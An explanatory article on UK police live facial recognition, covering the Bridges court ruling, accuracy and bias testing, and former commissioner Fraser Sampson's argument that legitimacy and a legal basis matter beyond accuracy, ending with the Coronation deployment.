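# Fraser Sampson on police live facial recognition: legitimacy, public trust and legal basis

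## How police facial recognition works and what the Bridges judgment required (2017–2022)

Fraser Sampson is a British solicitor and former police officer who served from March 2021 to October 2023 as the first Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, an independent official overseeing how police use fingerprints, DNA and public cameras. He supports police use of live facial recognition (LFR), software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of images of people who are wanted or listed for other reasons. He does not think better software settles whether police may use it to scan crowds. In the foreword to the *Commissioner for the Retention and Use of Biometric Material Annual Report* (2023), he wrote that police should do what is technically possible only where the law permits it and "in a way that the citizen is prepared to support". At the end of his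 term, in the *Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's annual report 2022 to 2023*, he still called himself "a firm advocate" of appropriate police use and asked for "an overarching accountability framework" to go with it. His answers on what form the law should take have varied over the years.

South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, carried out most of the early police work with live facial recognition (LFR). South Wales Police have used LFR since 2017, mostly at concerts, festivals and sporting events. The Met ran ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019 and began operational use in early 2020, according to Fussey and Murray (2023) in *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*. The litigation over South Wales did not concern retrospective facial recognition, which searches stored images for a face after an event.

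### From camera to alert

The Court of Appeal described the South Wales system stage by stage in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Before a deployment, police compile a watchlist, mostly from custody photographs, and the software turns each face on it into a template, a set of numbers representing the facial features. During the deployment, cameras on a van or a pole film everyone who comes within range. The software finds the faces in the footage, makes a template of each and compares it with the watchlist templates. It gives each comparison a similarity score, and a higher score means a match is more likely.

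Police set a match threshold, the score above which the system alerts an officer. The manufacturer generally suggests a value, but most systems let the user choose any. A lower threshold produces more false alerts, where the person flagged is not the person on the watchlist, while a higher one misses more people who are on it. Setting the threshold is therefore partly a policy decision about which kind of error is more acceptable to the police.

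An alert does not automatically lead to a stop. In South Wales, an officer at the screen compared the two images and took no action if they seemed to show different people. If they seemed to show the same person, officers nearby might speak to that person or use their ordinary powers to search or arrest. The system deleted every passer-by's biometric template immediately, whether or not there was a match. The force kept the images behind an alert for up to 24 hours, and kept both the report naming the person and the ordinary CCTV footage for 31 days.

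### A worked example

In a hypothetical crowd of 100,000 passers-by, 20 are on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of them and gives one false alert for every 10,000 people who are not listed. Police get 18 true alerts and miss two people. The other 99,980 passers-by trigger about 10 false alerts, so about 10 of the roughly 28 alerts are wrong.

A force could correctly report this as a false alert rate of 0.01% of everyone scanned, and a critic could correctly report that 36% of alerts were false. The first figure is an unlisted passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged. The second is the chance that an alert is wrong, which an officer should keep in mind when approaching someone. Big Brother Watch (2023), a campaign group opposed to the technology, accuses the Met of choosing the measure that makes the system look better. It cites a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, where the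 cameras scanned 8,600 faces and the software produced seven false alerts and one genuine one, so false alerts made up 0.08% of faces and 88% of alerts. The complaint has some merit, though the share of wrong alerts depends on the crowd as well as the software. If the invented crowd contained 200 listed people instead of 20 and nothing else changed, the share would fall from 36% to about 5%.

The false alert rate can also vary widely. A Met spokesperson told The Independent that an unlisted person has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a false alert. At that rate, the hypothetical crowd would produce about 100 false alerts alongside the same 18 true ones. The Met later reported a rate of 0.0003% over more than three million faces, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, or roughly one false alert for every three such crowds.

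Even if the rate were zero, police would still have scanned 99,980 other people to find 18. Whether that was justified would depend partly on whether the 20 were murder suspects or people of vague interest to the police, whether officers had any reason to expect them there, and whether a less intrusive method would have found them. Several of these questions came before the courts in the Bridges case.

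### Two days in Cardiff

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, brought the claim with the support of the organisation Liberty. He complained about two deployments and the continuing use of LFR in the area. On 21 December 2017 a marked police van stood in Queen Street, a busy shopping area, from 8am to 4pm. Its watchlists named 382 people wanted on warrants, 536 suspects and one person suspected of a serious crime. The system produced ten possible matches, of which eight were correct, and officers made two arrests. Bridges said he came within six to ten feet of the van and saw no notice until he was close to it.

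On 27 March 2018 the cameras covered the entrance to a defence exhibition at the Motorpoint Arena while Bridges was protesting outside. The one alert that day correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report at the previous year's event, and police took no further action.

South Wales Police could not check whether their cameras had filmed Bridges on either day, and accepted for pragmatic reasons that they had. Nobody disputed that the force may have scanned 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments, or that the overwhelming majority belonged to people the police did not suspect of anything.

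The High Court ruled for the police on 4 September 2019. It agreed with Bridges that LFR interferes with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, even if the software holds a person's data only momentarily. But it found the interference lawful. It held that the police had a common-law power to gather information this way, and that data protection legislation, codes of practice and the force's own policies together sufficiently controlled how they used it. The judges also found both deployments proportionate and rejected the data protection and equality claims.

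Bridges appealed on five grounds, and on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of them. Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of Automatic Facial Recognition Technology Unlawful*, described the case as the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

### Who goes on the list, and where the cameras go

Ground 1 was about whether the scanning was "in accordance with the law". To meet that test, an interference with privacy must rest on rules that people can find and understand, that have foreseeable consequences, and that limit official discretion. The court accepted that more intrusive measures need more precise rules, so it had to decide how intrusive LFR was. The judges rejected the police lawyers' comparison with taking photographs or using CCTV because the technology was new and automated, it captured large numbers of people of no interest to the police, and data protection law classed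 the data as sensitive. They placed LFR between the police record-keeping on protesters that British courts had allowed and the blanket retention of DNA and fingerprints that the European Court of Human Rights had condemned.

By that standard, the South Wales rules left too much to individual officers. Under the force's privacy assessment, a watchlist could include suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The last category could cover anyone who interested the police. A later assessment omitted it, which did not help the force's case.

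The force's policy also set no limit on where the system could be used. It said only that the force had used it at all types of event, from music and sport to indoor arenas. The judges suggested, as an example, that the force could be required to have reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be present. They suspected that good rules on who could be put on a watchlist would often settle the question of location too. They also wanted the rules to require automatic deletion of non-matches, which the existing policy only described.

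None of this required a new Act of Parliament. Under settled human rights law, the rules need not be in statute, provided they operate within a framework of law and someone can enforce them. A force's own policy can be one of these rules if the force publishes it. Both sides by then accepted that the police had the power to use LFR, and the Data Protection Act 2018 already supplied an important part of the framework. The court declined to draft the missing policy or to decide whether it belonged in a national code or in local documents. It also limited its ruling to South Wales and would not consider what might follow if police connected the software to the country's CCTV network.

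A police force could fix these defects by writing a better policy, so the judgment gives limited help to those who, like Sampson, want Parliament to set the limits. The case for a statute needs other grounds. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had supported Bridges on this issue but was also cautious about the ruling. The ICO (2020) said that public trust needed "a clear legal framework" and called the ruling a useful step towards one.

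### Why Bridges lost on proportionality

The judges had already found the scanning unlawful, so they did not need to consider ground 2, proportionality, which asks whether an interference is greater than its purpose justifies. They considered it anyway because they had heard full argument, and they rejected it. Bridges's lawyers did not dispute that the police aim was important or that LFR served it, and they did not argue for a less intrusive alternative. They argued that the High Court had weighed the benefits of each deployment against the effect on Bridges alone, although everyone else who passed the cameras had been scanned too.

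The Court of Appeal replied that Bridges had framed his claim around what the police did to him. In any event, it found the effect on each of the other people as negligible as the effect on him. The judges wrote that balancing was "not a question of simple multiplication", and that a trivial impact does not become weighty because many people share it.

This is the most debatable part of the judgment. If one scan followed by instant deletion has almost no impact, then neither do 99,980 of them, and the size of the crowd is irrelevant. Yet under ground 1 the same judges treated the mass capture of faces as a reason to demand stricter rules. The two positions can be reconciled, since one concerns the quality of the rules and the other the harm done on a particular day, but there is a tension between them. The judges thought, however, that it may well be right to weigh the effect on everybody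 when someone challenges a general policy.

### Data protection and the equality duty

Ground 3 followed almost automatically from ground 1. The 2018 Act required the force to assess the risks of its data processing and say how it would address them. The court rejected some criticisms of South Wales's assessment, since it mentioned Article 8 and made clear that the force meant to process as many people as possible. But the force had assumed that it was complying with Article 8. It had missed the excessive discretion over watchlists and locations, so it could not have assessed the resulting risks.

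Ground 4, which concerned a separate policy document that the same Act requires for sensitive data, failed. Both deployments took place before the Act came into force, the regulator issued its guidance only in November 2019, and South Wales Police had since revised the document.

Ground 5 concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider the discriminatory effects of their actions. Bridges argued that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased, but did not allege that it was. The force's evidence came from a constable, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and saw no sign of bias. Of the alerts for men, 66% were false, compared with 82% for women, although a number of the women's false alerts involved two people on the watchlist with unusually generic faces. White people accounted for about 98% of the true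 alerts and about 98% of the false ones.

Edgell knew who had set off an alert but not who had walked past without doing so. Nobody can work out an error rate for any group without those totals, and the force could not obtain them because the system deletes the data of people who do not match. Deleting the data protects privacy but also removes the evidence about bias, so police have to test the software in some other way. The manufacturer would not release the details of its training data, for commercial reasons. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, could not say whether this product was biased, only that common systems had shown bias and that South Wales Police could not assess whether this one did.

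That was enough for the court. The duty belongs to the police, who cannot delegate it to a supplier. Having an officer check every alert does not satisfy it either, since people also misidentify faces. The High Court had thought the force's approach adequate for a trial, but the Court of Appeal thought a trial was, if anything, the time to find out whether the software was biased. The issue persists. In the Met report that BBC News covered, eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, though the Met called the sample very small and the imbalance statistically insignificant.

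The parties agreed that a declaration of unlawfulness was remedy enough. The court did not ban the technology.

### New guidance and the return to Oxford Circus

The Home Office added paragraphs on Bridges to its Surveillance Camera Code, the government code of practice for cameras in public places, and the revised version took effect in January 2022. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published national guidance on LFR. Sampson welcomed the guidance but objected to using facial recognition to find "potential witnesses". In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that he did not know what a potential witness was and supposed it meant a member of the public. His objection concerns the "who" question, since a category that might include anyone present at an event looks hardly narrower than the one the judges had rejected.

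Police in South Wales and London both kept live facial recognition. Fussey and Murray (2023) write that both forces set up temporary cameras at a fixed place for a fixed period, while officers watch the feed from a control centre.

The Met's use had lapsed before the appeal ruling, after a poor run in February 2020. The Independent's *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London* reports that 4,600 faces were scanned at Stratford without an alert, and that a technical fault then halted an attempt at Oxford Circus. It also reports that seven of the eight alerts in a later deployment there were false, and that officers questioned five innocent people.

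The force returned to Oxford Circus on 28 January 2022, the day after the government relaxed its rules on face masks. It scanned 12,120 people and got 11 alerts, one of which it counted as false; officers stopped seven people and arrested four, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus*. On 7 July it scanned about 16,500 faces, which led to four alerts and three arrests, according to UKAuthority's *Metropolitan Police claims success in use of live facial recognition*, which took its figures from the Met's record. Officers could not find the fourth person in the crowd. Another deployment used a watchlist of 6,747 and produced a single alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *36,420 individuals were scanned in a Live Facial Recognition trial* (2022), a summary of a *Daily Mail* report.

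Computer Weekly's *Met Police ramps up facial recognition despite ongoing concerns* (2022) reported six Met deployments that year, with about 144,000 people scanned and eight arrests, or one arrest for about every 18,000 people scanned. Whether that is a good return depends heavily on the offences. According to the article, those behind the January arrests ranged from alleged death threats to an unspecified traffic offence.

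The Met's yield and the size of its watchlists have both since risen. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records 18,285 faces checked against a watchlist of 16,843 in Ilford on 6 January, with 12 alerts, all of them true, and seven arrests. The High Court considered the Met's policy in the Thompson and Carlo case and gave judgment in 2026.

### The post Sampson took

Sampson took office on 1 March 2021, after the appeal ruling and before the Met resumed live facial recognition deployments. He had joined West Yorkshire Police on leaving school, served with British Transport Police, and then become a solicitor specialising in policing law. The government gave him two posts that the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 had created separately, Biometrics Commissioner and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. Sampson (2021) explained in *Appointment of Professor Fraser Sampson*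 that police facial recognition had brought the two subjects together because it is a camera technology with biometric capabilities.

His powers still differed between the two roles after the merger. As Biometrics Commissioner, he reviewed police decisions to keep people's fingerprints and DNA on national security grounds, and could order deletion. But for policing purposes, the government defined biometrics as only fingerprints and DNA. Faces on street cameras therefore came under his role as Surveillance Camera Commissioner, in which he had no power to inspect or enforce. He could encourage forces to follow the Surveillance Camera Code, review how it was working, advise ministers about it and report.

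The Code had limited legal force. The Home Secretary first issued it in 2013, under the 2012 Act, with 12 guiding principles. Only police and local authorities in England and Wales must take it into account. A force is not liable merely for failing to follow it, though a court may take the failure into account. The version considered in Bridges required facial recognition to be clearly justified, proportionate and suitably validated, with a human involved before any decision that harmed someone. Sampson still valued the Code. In his 2023 report as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, he called it the only legal instrument that expressly acknowledged a legitimate police role for LFR, and regretted that the Home Office had left ethics and human rights out of the 2022 revision.

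In February 2023 Sampson had seven staff, all provided by the Home Office. Civil Service World's *Home Office officials accused of ignoring government commissioner* quoted his complaint that he never had a full complement. By then the government was legislating to abolish the Code and the camera half of his job. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked what extra powers might help him monitor the police, he replied that it might be more effective if the people he questioned "knew that there was an 'or else'".

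## Sampson's argument that accuracy does not settle legitimacy (2021–early 2023)

Two months into the job, Sampson opposed banning police from using facial recognition. He told the Financial Times in *Police should not be banned from using facial recognition technology* (2021) that police would have "no alternative" but to use it, partly because criminals were also relying on sophisticated technology. The European Commission had just published draft AI rules that he thought could let countries ban police facial recognition altogether. He said blanket bans "may well be premature" and asked for "discretion for decision makers".

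The newspaper took him to mean that police, not lawmakers, should decide. It contrasted him with Paul Wiles, the last Biometrics Commissioner, who had wanted Parliament to regulate police biometrics. FindBiometrics' *UK Surveillance Commissioner Sides With Police in Facial Recognition Debate* went further and said his sympathies lay with law enforcement rather than the public. Both readings are a bit unfair, because Wiles had not backed a blanket ban either, as Biometric Update's *UK Commissioner defends face biometrics use by police as practical necessity* pointed out, and Sampson expected police to use their discretion within some future framework. He also described his task as balancing what is technically possible, what is legal and what communities will support, but he did not yet say who should judge what communities will support. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University,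 told the newspaper that abuses in the United States made it hard to justify giving police complete discretion.

### The argument in five steps

Sampson made the rest of his case piecemeal over the next two years. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Algorithms have improved, so early trial data mislead. In February 2023 he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people still confronted the Met's chief with results from 2014 or 2015, which in technological terms were "a fossil".
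2. Police must still show that a system is free of statistically important bias, and publish the evidence, "before you even think of using it".
3. Good test results do not answer people's fears. Some of the fear is emotional, he told the committee, and people are unlikely to change their minds "just by pointing to an algorithm".
4. Police therefore have to weigh what is possible, what is lawful and what is acceptable. He had suggested this in 2021, and in his annual report as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner he called it the "acid test" for any system of accountability.
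5. Parliament should judge what is acceptable. He reached this conclusion in April 2022.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is weak in this form. People can go on fearing something harmless, and a government could reasonably respond with better publicity. The annual report makes a stronger argument that doesn't depend on how anyone feels, which is that even a system with 100% accuracy must be proportionate. Sampson wanted forces to publish the number of arrests and the seriousness of the offences alongside the total number of faces scanned.

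The argument also has a gap before the fifth step, because Parliament can approve things that much of the public dislikes. A vote would make somebody answerable for the decision without showing that people accept it.

Sampson's office hosted a public debate at the London School of Economics in June 2022. Among those who responded, concern about an insufficient legal basis or lack of regulation rose from 49% before the debate to 71% afterwards, while concern about accuracy was 29% both times. These results fit his argument, but around 90% of the audience had some involvement in the subject, and he warned against treating them as typical. In research described in the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police use, putting it ahead of officer training and safeguards against bias. The wider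 public may care more about accuracy than Sampson's argument implies, though they could also want other limits.

### His reply to the College of Policing

Sampson first called for Parliament to decide in *The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's response to the College of Policing* (April 2022), his reply to the College's national guidance on LFR. He raised a series of objections in it.

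Sampson objected to "potential witnesses" partly on logical grounds. A witness has normally agreed to help, so police already know who the person is. He asked why police would have a picture to search with if they didn't know. He overlooked cases where police have a CCTV still of an unnamed bystander, but his main worry applies to those cases too. Police might track people down because a system placed them at the scene, then "invite" them to say what they saw, which he called "somewhat sinister". He could accept retrospective facial recognition after a terrorist attack or natural disaster, if the exception was drafted carefully enough not to cover everything else.

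He also questioned the use of police personnel as test subjects, on what the guidance called a "Blue Watchlist". Ethnic minorities are under-represented in British policing, so a test on officers could miss the differences it should detect. He saw a similar risk in having people check alerts.

On counter-terrorism, Sampson recalled Jean Charles de Menezes, whom police shot dead in London after a surveillance officer misidentified his face. He asked whether a judge, rather than a senior officer, should approve the use of LFR if police came to rely on it in such extreme circumstances. The case shows that a single wrong identification can lead to a death, but a human made that mistake, and better software might have prevented it.

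Sampson's broadest objection was that the guidance treated LFR mainly as a matter of data rights. If people stop travelling, meeting or talking openly because they think police are watching, they have lost some freedom even if the police keep all the data secure. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Sampson thought research and court cases had documented it well, but he was less certain about its extent in Britain. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether British surveillance struck the right balance with free expression and association, he said that nobody had evidence that it did, and that his guess was "probably not".

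Finally, he asked whether citizens were moving from a presumption of innocence to being "suspected until we have proved our identity". The presumption of innocence strictly concerns criminal trials. Officers at Oxford Circus that January had also stopped only seven of the 12,120 people scanned, but Sampson was asking what would happen if such stops became common in cities, at stations and outside schools. He wrote that a change of that size needed parliamentary debate, not just professional guidance.

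### Data protection and old custody photographs

Ministers tended to treat police cameras as a data protection issue. Sampson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that LFR was "no more just data protection than DNA profiling is just chemistry". He said almost every activity involves data, just as many involve electricity, but nobody would ask the energy regulator to oversee everything that uses electricity. It matters who holds the data and what they can do to you with it. A shop and a police force might run the same software, but only the police can arrest the person it picks out.

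Sampson illustrated the limits of data protection law with the case of David Fuller, a double murderer who filmed himself abusing corpses in mortuaries. The law covers only living people, so it would not have applied to the footage, however much it distressed relatives. Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, publicly agreed with Sampson that police surveillance raises questions beyond data protection.

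Sampson discussed trust in his evidence because he assumed that the technology would sometimes fail. A traffic camera in Bristol had read the word "knitter" on a woman's jumper as the number plate of a Mr Knight in Surrey, who received a penalty notice. No human would have made that mistake. Sampson said that an organisation the public generally trusts gets "the benefit of the doubt" when something goes wrong. Without that trust, people are more likely to see each error as proof that the whole system is rotten.

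By this standard the police had started badly with their custody photographs, which they take of everyone they arrest. In 2012 a court told them to stop keeping pictures of people who had done nothing wrong, and to delete them within months rather than years. Sampson estimated in 2023 that police still had several million of these pictures. The police and the Home Office explained that they could not delete pictures from the database in bulk. Sampson replied that the European Court of Human Rights had already rejected that kind of excuse, and that the country and its police, not the people in the photographs, had built the database.

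Most forces left individuals to find out for themselves that they could apply for deletion. Sampson noted that some groups may be less confident than others that applying would make a difference. Northern Ireland's police did not have the problem, probably because their computer systems linked investigations more clearly to their outcomes.

In his annual report, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner called it "more worrying" that LFR watchlists reportedly included pictures of people whom police had arrested but never charged. A better algorithm would not help here, because it would match an innocent person more reliably to a photograph that the police should have deleted.

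### When police may have a duty to use it

Sampson thought there were also risks in not using LFR. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and can require the state to take active steps to protect people. He cited the case that victims of the serial sex attacker John Worboys brought over the police failure to investigate properly. As the technology improves, he told the committee, the public will expect police to explain why they did not use it when it could have protected someone. He agreed that being able to do something doesn't mean you should, but said that for the police, sometimes "it might mean that you should".

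In the annual report he applied this to bans, arguing that anyone who denies police a technology becomes responsible for that decision in every situation where it might have helped, and "will need to be very sure of their ground". This is a good argument against a permanent, total ban. It is less useful for deciding on a particular deployment, since the duty to protect supports LFR only where it would have worked. Sampson also expected public support to vary with the purpose, with people accepting a search for a vulnerable missing person more readily than one for suspects.

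### Testing the police algorithm

The best independent test of the police software was published weeks after Sampson gave evidence in February 2023. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran it for the Met and South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that 405 volunteers, mostly from agencies for film extras, with some police cadets, walked past the cameras at four deployments in London and one in Cardiff in summer 2022. The laboratory later replayed the footage through NeoFace V4, the NEC software that both forces used.

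It ran the footage against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody images, with equal numbers of men and women from Asian, Black and White groups. It used a list far larger than any real watchlist because false alerts are rare, and more comparisons produce more of them to study. The volunteers passed through the cameras' view about 4,000 times, with Asian volunteers making 26% of the passes, Black volunteers 29% and White volunteers 45%.

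| Match threshold | Listed volunteers recognised | Asian volunteers falsely matched | Black volunteers falsely matched | White volunteers falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At the manufacturer's default threshold of 0.60, recognition rose to 89% with looser settings for detecting faces in the London footage. Scaling the results down to a watchlist of 10,000 gives about one false alert per 6,000 unlisted passers-by. Earlier versions had recognised 72% of listed people, with one false alert per 1,000 passers-by, on smaller watchlists, so Sampson was right that the old figures were out of date.

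The results on bias are harder to interpret. At a threshold of 0.60, Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups or between men and women. The software recognised 91% of Asian, 89% of White and 86% of Black volunteers. It recognised 83% of Black women, against 90% of everyone else, a gap just short of the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Recognition was significantly worse for volunteers under 21, probably in part because many were short cadets walking through a dense crowd.

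At a threshold of 0.56, two thirds of the volunteers falsely matched were Black, a statistically significant bias. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher where operationally possible.

A difference that is not statistically significant can still be real. With the looser settings, the software falsely matched seven people at 0.60, four Asian and three Black. If everyone had faced the same risk, there would have been only about a 1.5% chance that none of the seven was White. That figure deserves somewhat less weight because the comparison was chosen after the result was known, but seven people are too few to rule out a real difference. Using still photographs, Mansfield estimated that the false alert rate at 0.60 for a typical Met watchlist was about 1 in 4,300 for Black men and below 1 in 10,000 for White men.

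The study supports Sampson's argument with findings he could not have known about in February. The same software can look fair or biased depending on the match threshold police choose. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false alerts, mostly for Black passers-by. People still have to judge how many extra false alerts an extra arrest is worth, because an algorithm cannot settle that.

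### Is unequal error part of legitimacy?

One could object that Sampson separated accuracy from legitimacy too neatly. If the errors fall mainly on one group, its members have a reason to reject the practice that other people don't have, and a parliamentary vote would not remove that reason. Big Brother Watch (2023) made a similar argument in response to the study, saying that the study had confirmed race and sex biases and that police could use settings only to mitigate them. South Wales Police, which had paused LFR over concerns about discrimination, took the results as grounds to resume, according to LBC's *Police hail improved accuracy of facial recognition tech as campaigners urge ban*.

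Bell Ribeiro-Addy, a Labour MP, had put a similar point to Sampson at the Joint Committee on Human Rights. He largely accepted it, and treated accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy. He said a system must be proven unbiased before any use, and a force that can't explain its algorithm shouldn't expect public money for it or think it can meet its equality duty. He considered how police then deploy the system, and on which groups, a separate question that deserved the same challenge as any other police tactic.

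This answers the objection in principle, but somebody has to enforce the condition, and Ribeiro-Addy complained that nobody seemed able to stop a rollout. Sampson agreed that involving his office early would make sense, but police generally did not invite him to early discussions. He also knew of no case in which a data protection regulator had intervened in police use of surveillance.

Later tests have not settled the matter. During an Essex Police deployment of software from another company, Corsight, Cambridge researchers tested the system with nearly 200 recruits and found that it correctly identified only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. It was also significantly more likely to identify Black people than members of other ethnic groups, as Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial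 recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The force described this as a possible bias in positive identifications, which is a different problem from false alerts. If the system is more likely to identify a Black person than an equally wanted person from another ethnic group, police are enforcing the law unequally even when every match is correct.

According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the ICO, the data protection regulator, revealed in an audit that Essex Police had paused LFR, which it had last used in August 2025. The ICO said the force must reduce the risks before deploying it again. The force updated its software and policies, and by March 2026 was preparing to resume. The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software and found no statistically significant demographic differences at thresholds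 of 55 and 63 on that product's scale, two of the three it considered for operational fairness, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*.

The laboratory also tested a different algorithm, which police use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database, but in some circumstances was more likely to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups in its results. Sampson's rule would have required this evidence before police began facial searches of the database in 2013, but the government commissioned the test only in late 2023.

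### Suspend it, regulate it or license it

In 2022 Matthew Ryder QC published a legal review for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. He called for a statutory framework covering public and private use of biometrics, a legally binding code for live facial recognition (LFR), and a suspension of LFR in public until the framework was in place. He argued that it was still unclear when, if ever, the technology could be used lawfully.

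Tony Porter, Sampson's predecessor as Surveillance Camera Commissioner, agreed that a new legal framework was needed but disagreed with the suspension. *‘Unethical’ not to use LFR as a force for good* (Jacques, 2022) quotes him as saying that it would be unethical not to use LFR when it could save lives or protect children from traffickers. Porter said that legislation can take years, whereas the government could introduce a strong regulator "tomorrow". He was by then chief privacy officer at Corsight, the company whose software Essex later used, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome.

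Porter had a point about the drawbacks of waiting, but his alternative needed a regulator with real powers. Sampson held the closest existing post, and he could not stop a deployment. Without such a regulator, rejecting the suspension meant letting police continue to use live facial recognition under rules that Porter thought needed replacing.

Sampson's position was somewhere between the two. Writing to the Home Secretary in November 2022, he recognised "the need for legislation and guidance", which went well beyond his emphasis on police discretion 18 months earlier. The annual report sent with the letter noted Ryder's call for new primary legislation, but its warning about denying police technology is hard to reconcile with a suspension. As Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, he tentatively suggested two narrower controls. One was for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner,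 a senior judge who oversees covert surveillance, to approve some LFR deployments in advance. The other was to license some uses of the technology, an idea he had explored with the Biometrics Institute and thought "worthy of serious consideration".

Either control could stop a bad deployment before it began, which the Surveillance Camera Code could not do. But Sampson did not say which uses would need a licence, who would grant it or what an applicant would have to prove. The government maintained that there was "already a comprehensive framework", according to Computer Weekly's *Police tech needs clear legal rules, says biometrics regulator*.

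## The Coronation deployment and the plan to abolish the camera code (2023)

Six months after Sampson wrote to the Home Secretary about the need for legislation, the Met used LFR on the crowds at the Coronation of King Charles III. It announced the plan on 3 May 2023, three days before the ceremony, which about 11,500 officers would police. The watchlist would focus on people "whose attendance on Coronation Day would raise public protection concerns", according to Biometric Update's *Critics pan planned police use of facial recognition during King Charles' coronation*. The Met's examples were people wanted for offences, with outstanding arrest warrants or on offender management programmes, which supervise known offenders. The force also promised a low tolerance for disruption, "whether through protest or otherwise".

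These criteria were tighter than the catch-all category that the Court of Appeal rejected in Bridges. But the Met only gave examples of who could be on the list, and its own officers decided who raised a concern. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of intelligence, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 24 May that the list contained "some fixated individuals" who the police knew would attend and might do harm. Police use "fixated" for people with an obsessive interest in a public figure. Such people are an obvious worry at a royal event, but none of the published examples clearly covers them.

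### The assurance about protesters

Big Brother Watch (2023) called on the Home Secretary to urgently ban police LFR, and warned of "a serious chilling effect" on a day when thousands might want to celebrate or protest. It also predicted that the software would wrongly flag many people, because by its calculation 86% of the Met's alerts had been wrong. Emmanuelle Andrews of Liberty, which had supported Edward Bridges, feared that police would monitor anyone who wanted to exercise their right to protest. Privacy International's *London's Met Police use facial recognition to scan coronation crowds* noted that these fears were more pressing because Parliament had recently given the police new powers over protests.

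The Met later told Byline Times, for *Revealed* (2023), that it recognised the right to lawful protest and "to date" had not deployed overt LFR for that purpose. It added that it could use the tactic if intelligence showed that people who had "previously been engaged in criminal activity" would attend a protest. Taken literally, that could include someone whose only offence was blocking a road at an earlier demonstration. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using LFR, writes in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that in November 2025 the Met's Commissioner still would not rule out using it at a violent protest, though he said he would be nervous about the chilling effects.

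Outsiders cannot check the assurance for Coronation day. A member of the public asked the Metropolitan Police how many "persons of interest" were known protesters, and the force replied that it held no information (*Freedom of information request reference no: 01.FOI.23.030258*). Someone else asked for the reasons people were on the watchlist, with a total for each. The force refused, saying this was personal data, which is a strange reason because the request was for a list of categories. Chiswick told MPs that the force deletes every watchlist within 24 hours and had never produced a demographic breakdown of one, so nobody can check afterwards who was on it.

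### Two alerts and one arrest

Chiswick gave the committee most of the figures. The Met sent out three vans with a watchlist of just over 10,000 people, compared with its usual 8,000 or 9,000. The system produced two alerts, both correct. The Independent's *Wanted sex offender caught on facial recognition camera at King Charles coronation* reports that officers arrested one person, a 33-year-old man at Green Park, on recall to prison for breaching a sexual offences prevention order and not paying fines. He fitted the announced criteria, though nothing in the Met's statement suggested that he threatened the ceremony.

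The Next Web's *Controversial AI tech deployed at King's coronation* (2023) reported that the software had scanned footage from almost a million CCTV cameras. This contradicts Chiswick's evidence to MPs that the cameras on each van fed computers inside it and had no link to any other cameras.

The number of faces scanned is much harder to establish. The Metropolitan Police, asked how many images the cameras had captured, replied that the requester had misunderstood the technology, which uses a video stream. They pointed instead to their deployment log, which estimates how many people walked past. Press reports mostly give running totals. Byline Times obtained a figure of 247,764 faces for 13 deployments in 2023, but those deployments, which led to 12 arrests, included the King's birthday celebrations and several ordinary street operations.

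The three vans at the Coronation probably scanned fewer than 100,000 people, a rough ceiling based on other totals. In June, the London Assembly's *Mayor refuses to rule out use of live facial recognition* (2023) put the Met's operational total since 2020 at just over 250,000 faces. The force had scanned about 157,000 of those by the end of 2022, which leaves around 93,000 for its first eight deployments of 2023, three of them at the Coronation. This estimate is shaky because some of the release's figures may have been out of date. It counts only six arrests since 2020, although the Met had made seven in just two of its 2022 deployments.

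At the National Physical Laboratory's rate of roughly one false alert per 6,000 passers-by, the estimated 90,000 faces should have produced about 15, but there were none. Either far fewer people passed the vans or the Met used a threshold stricter than the default. Nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert.

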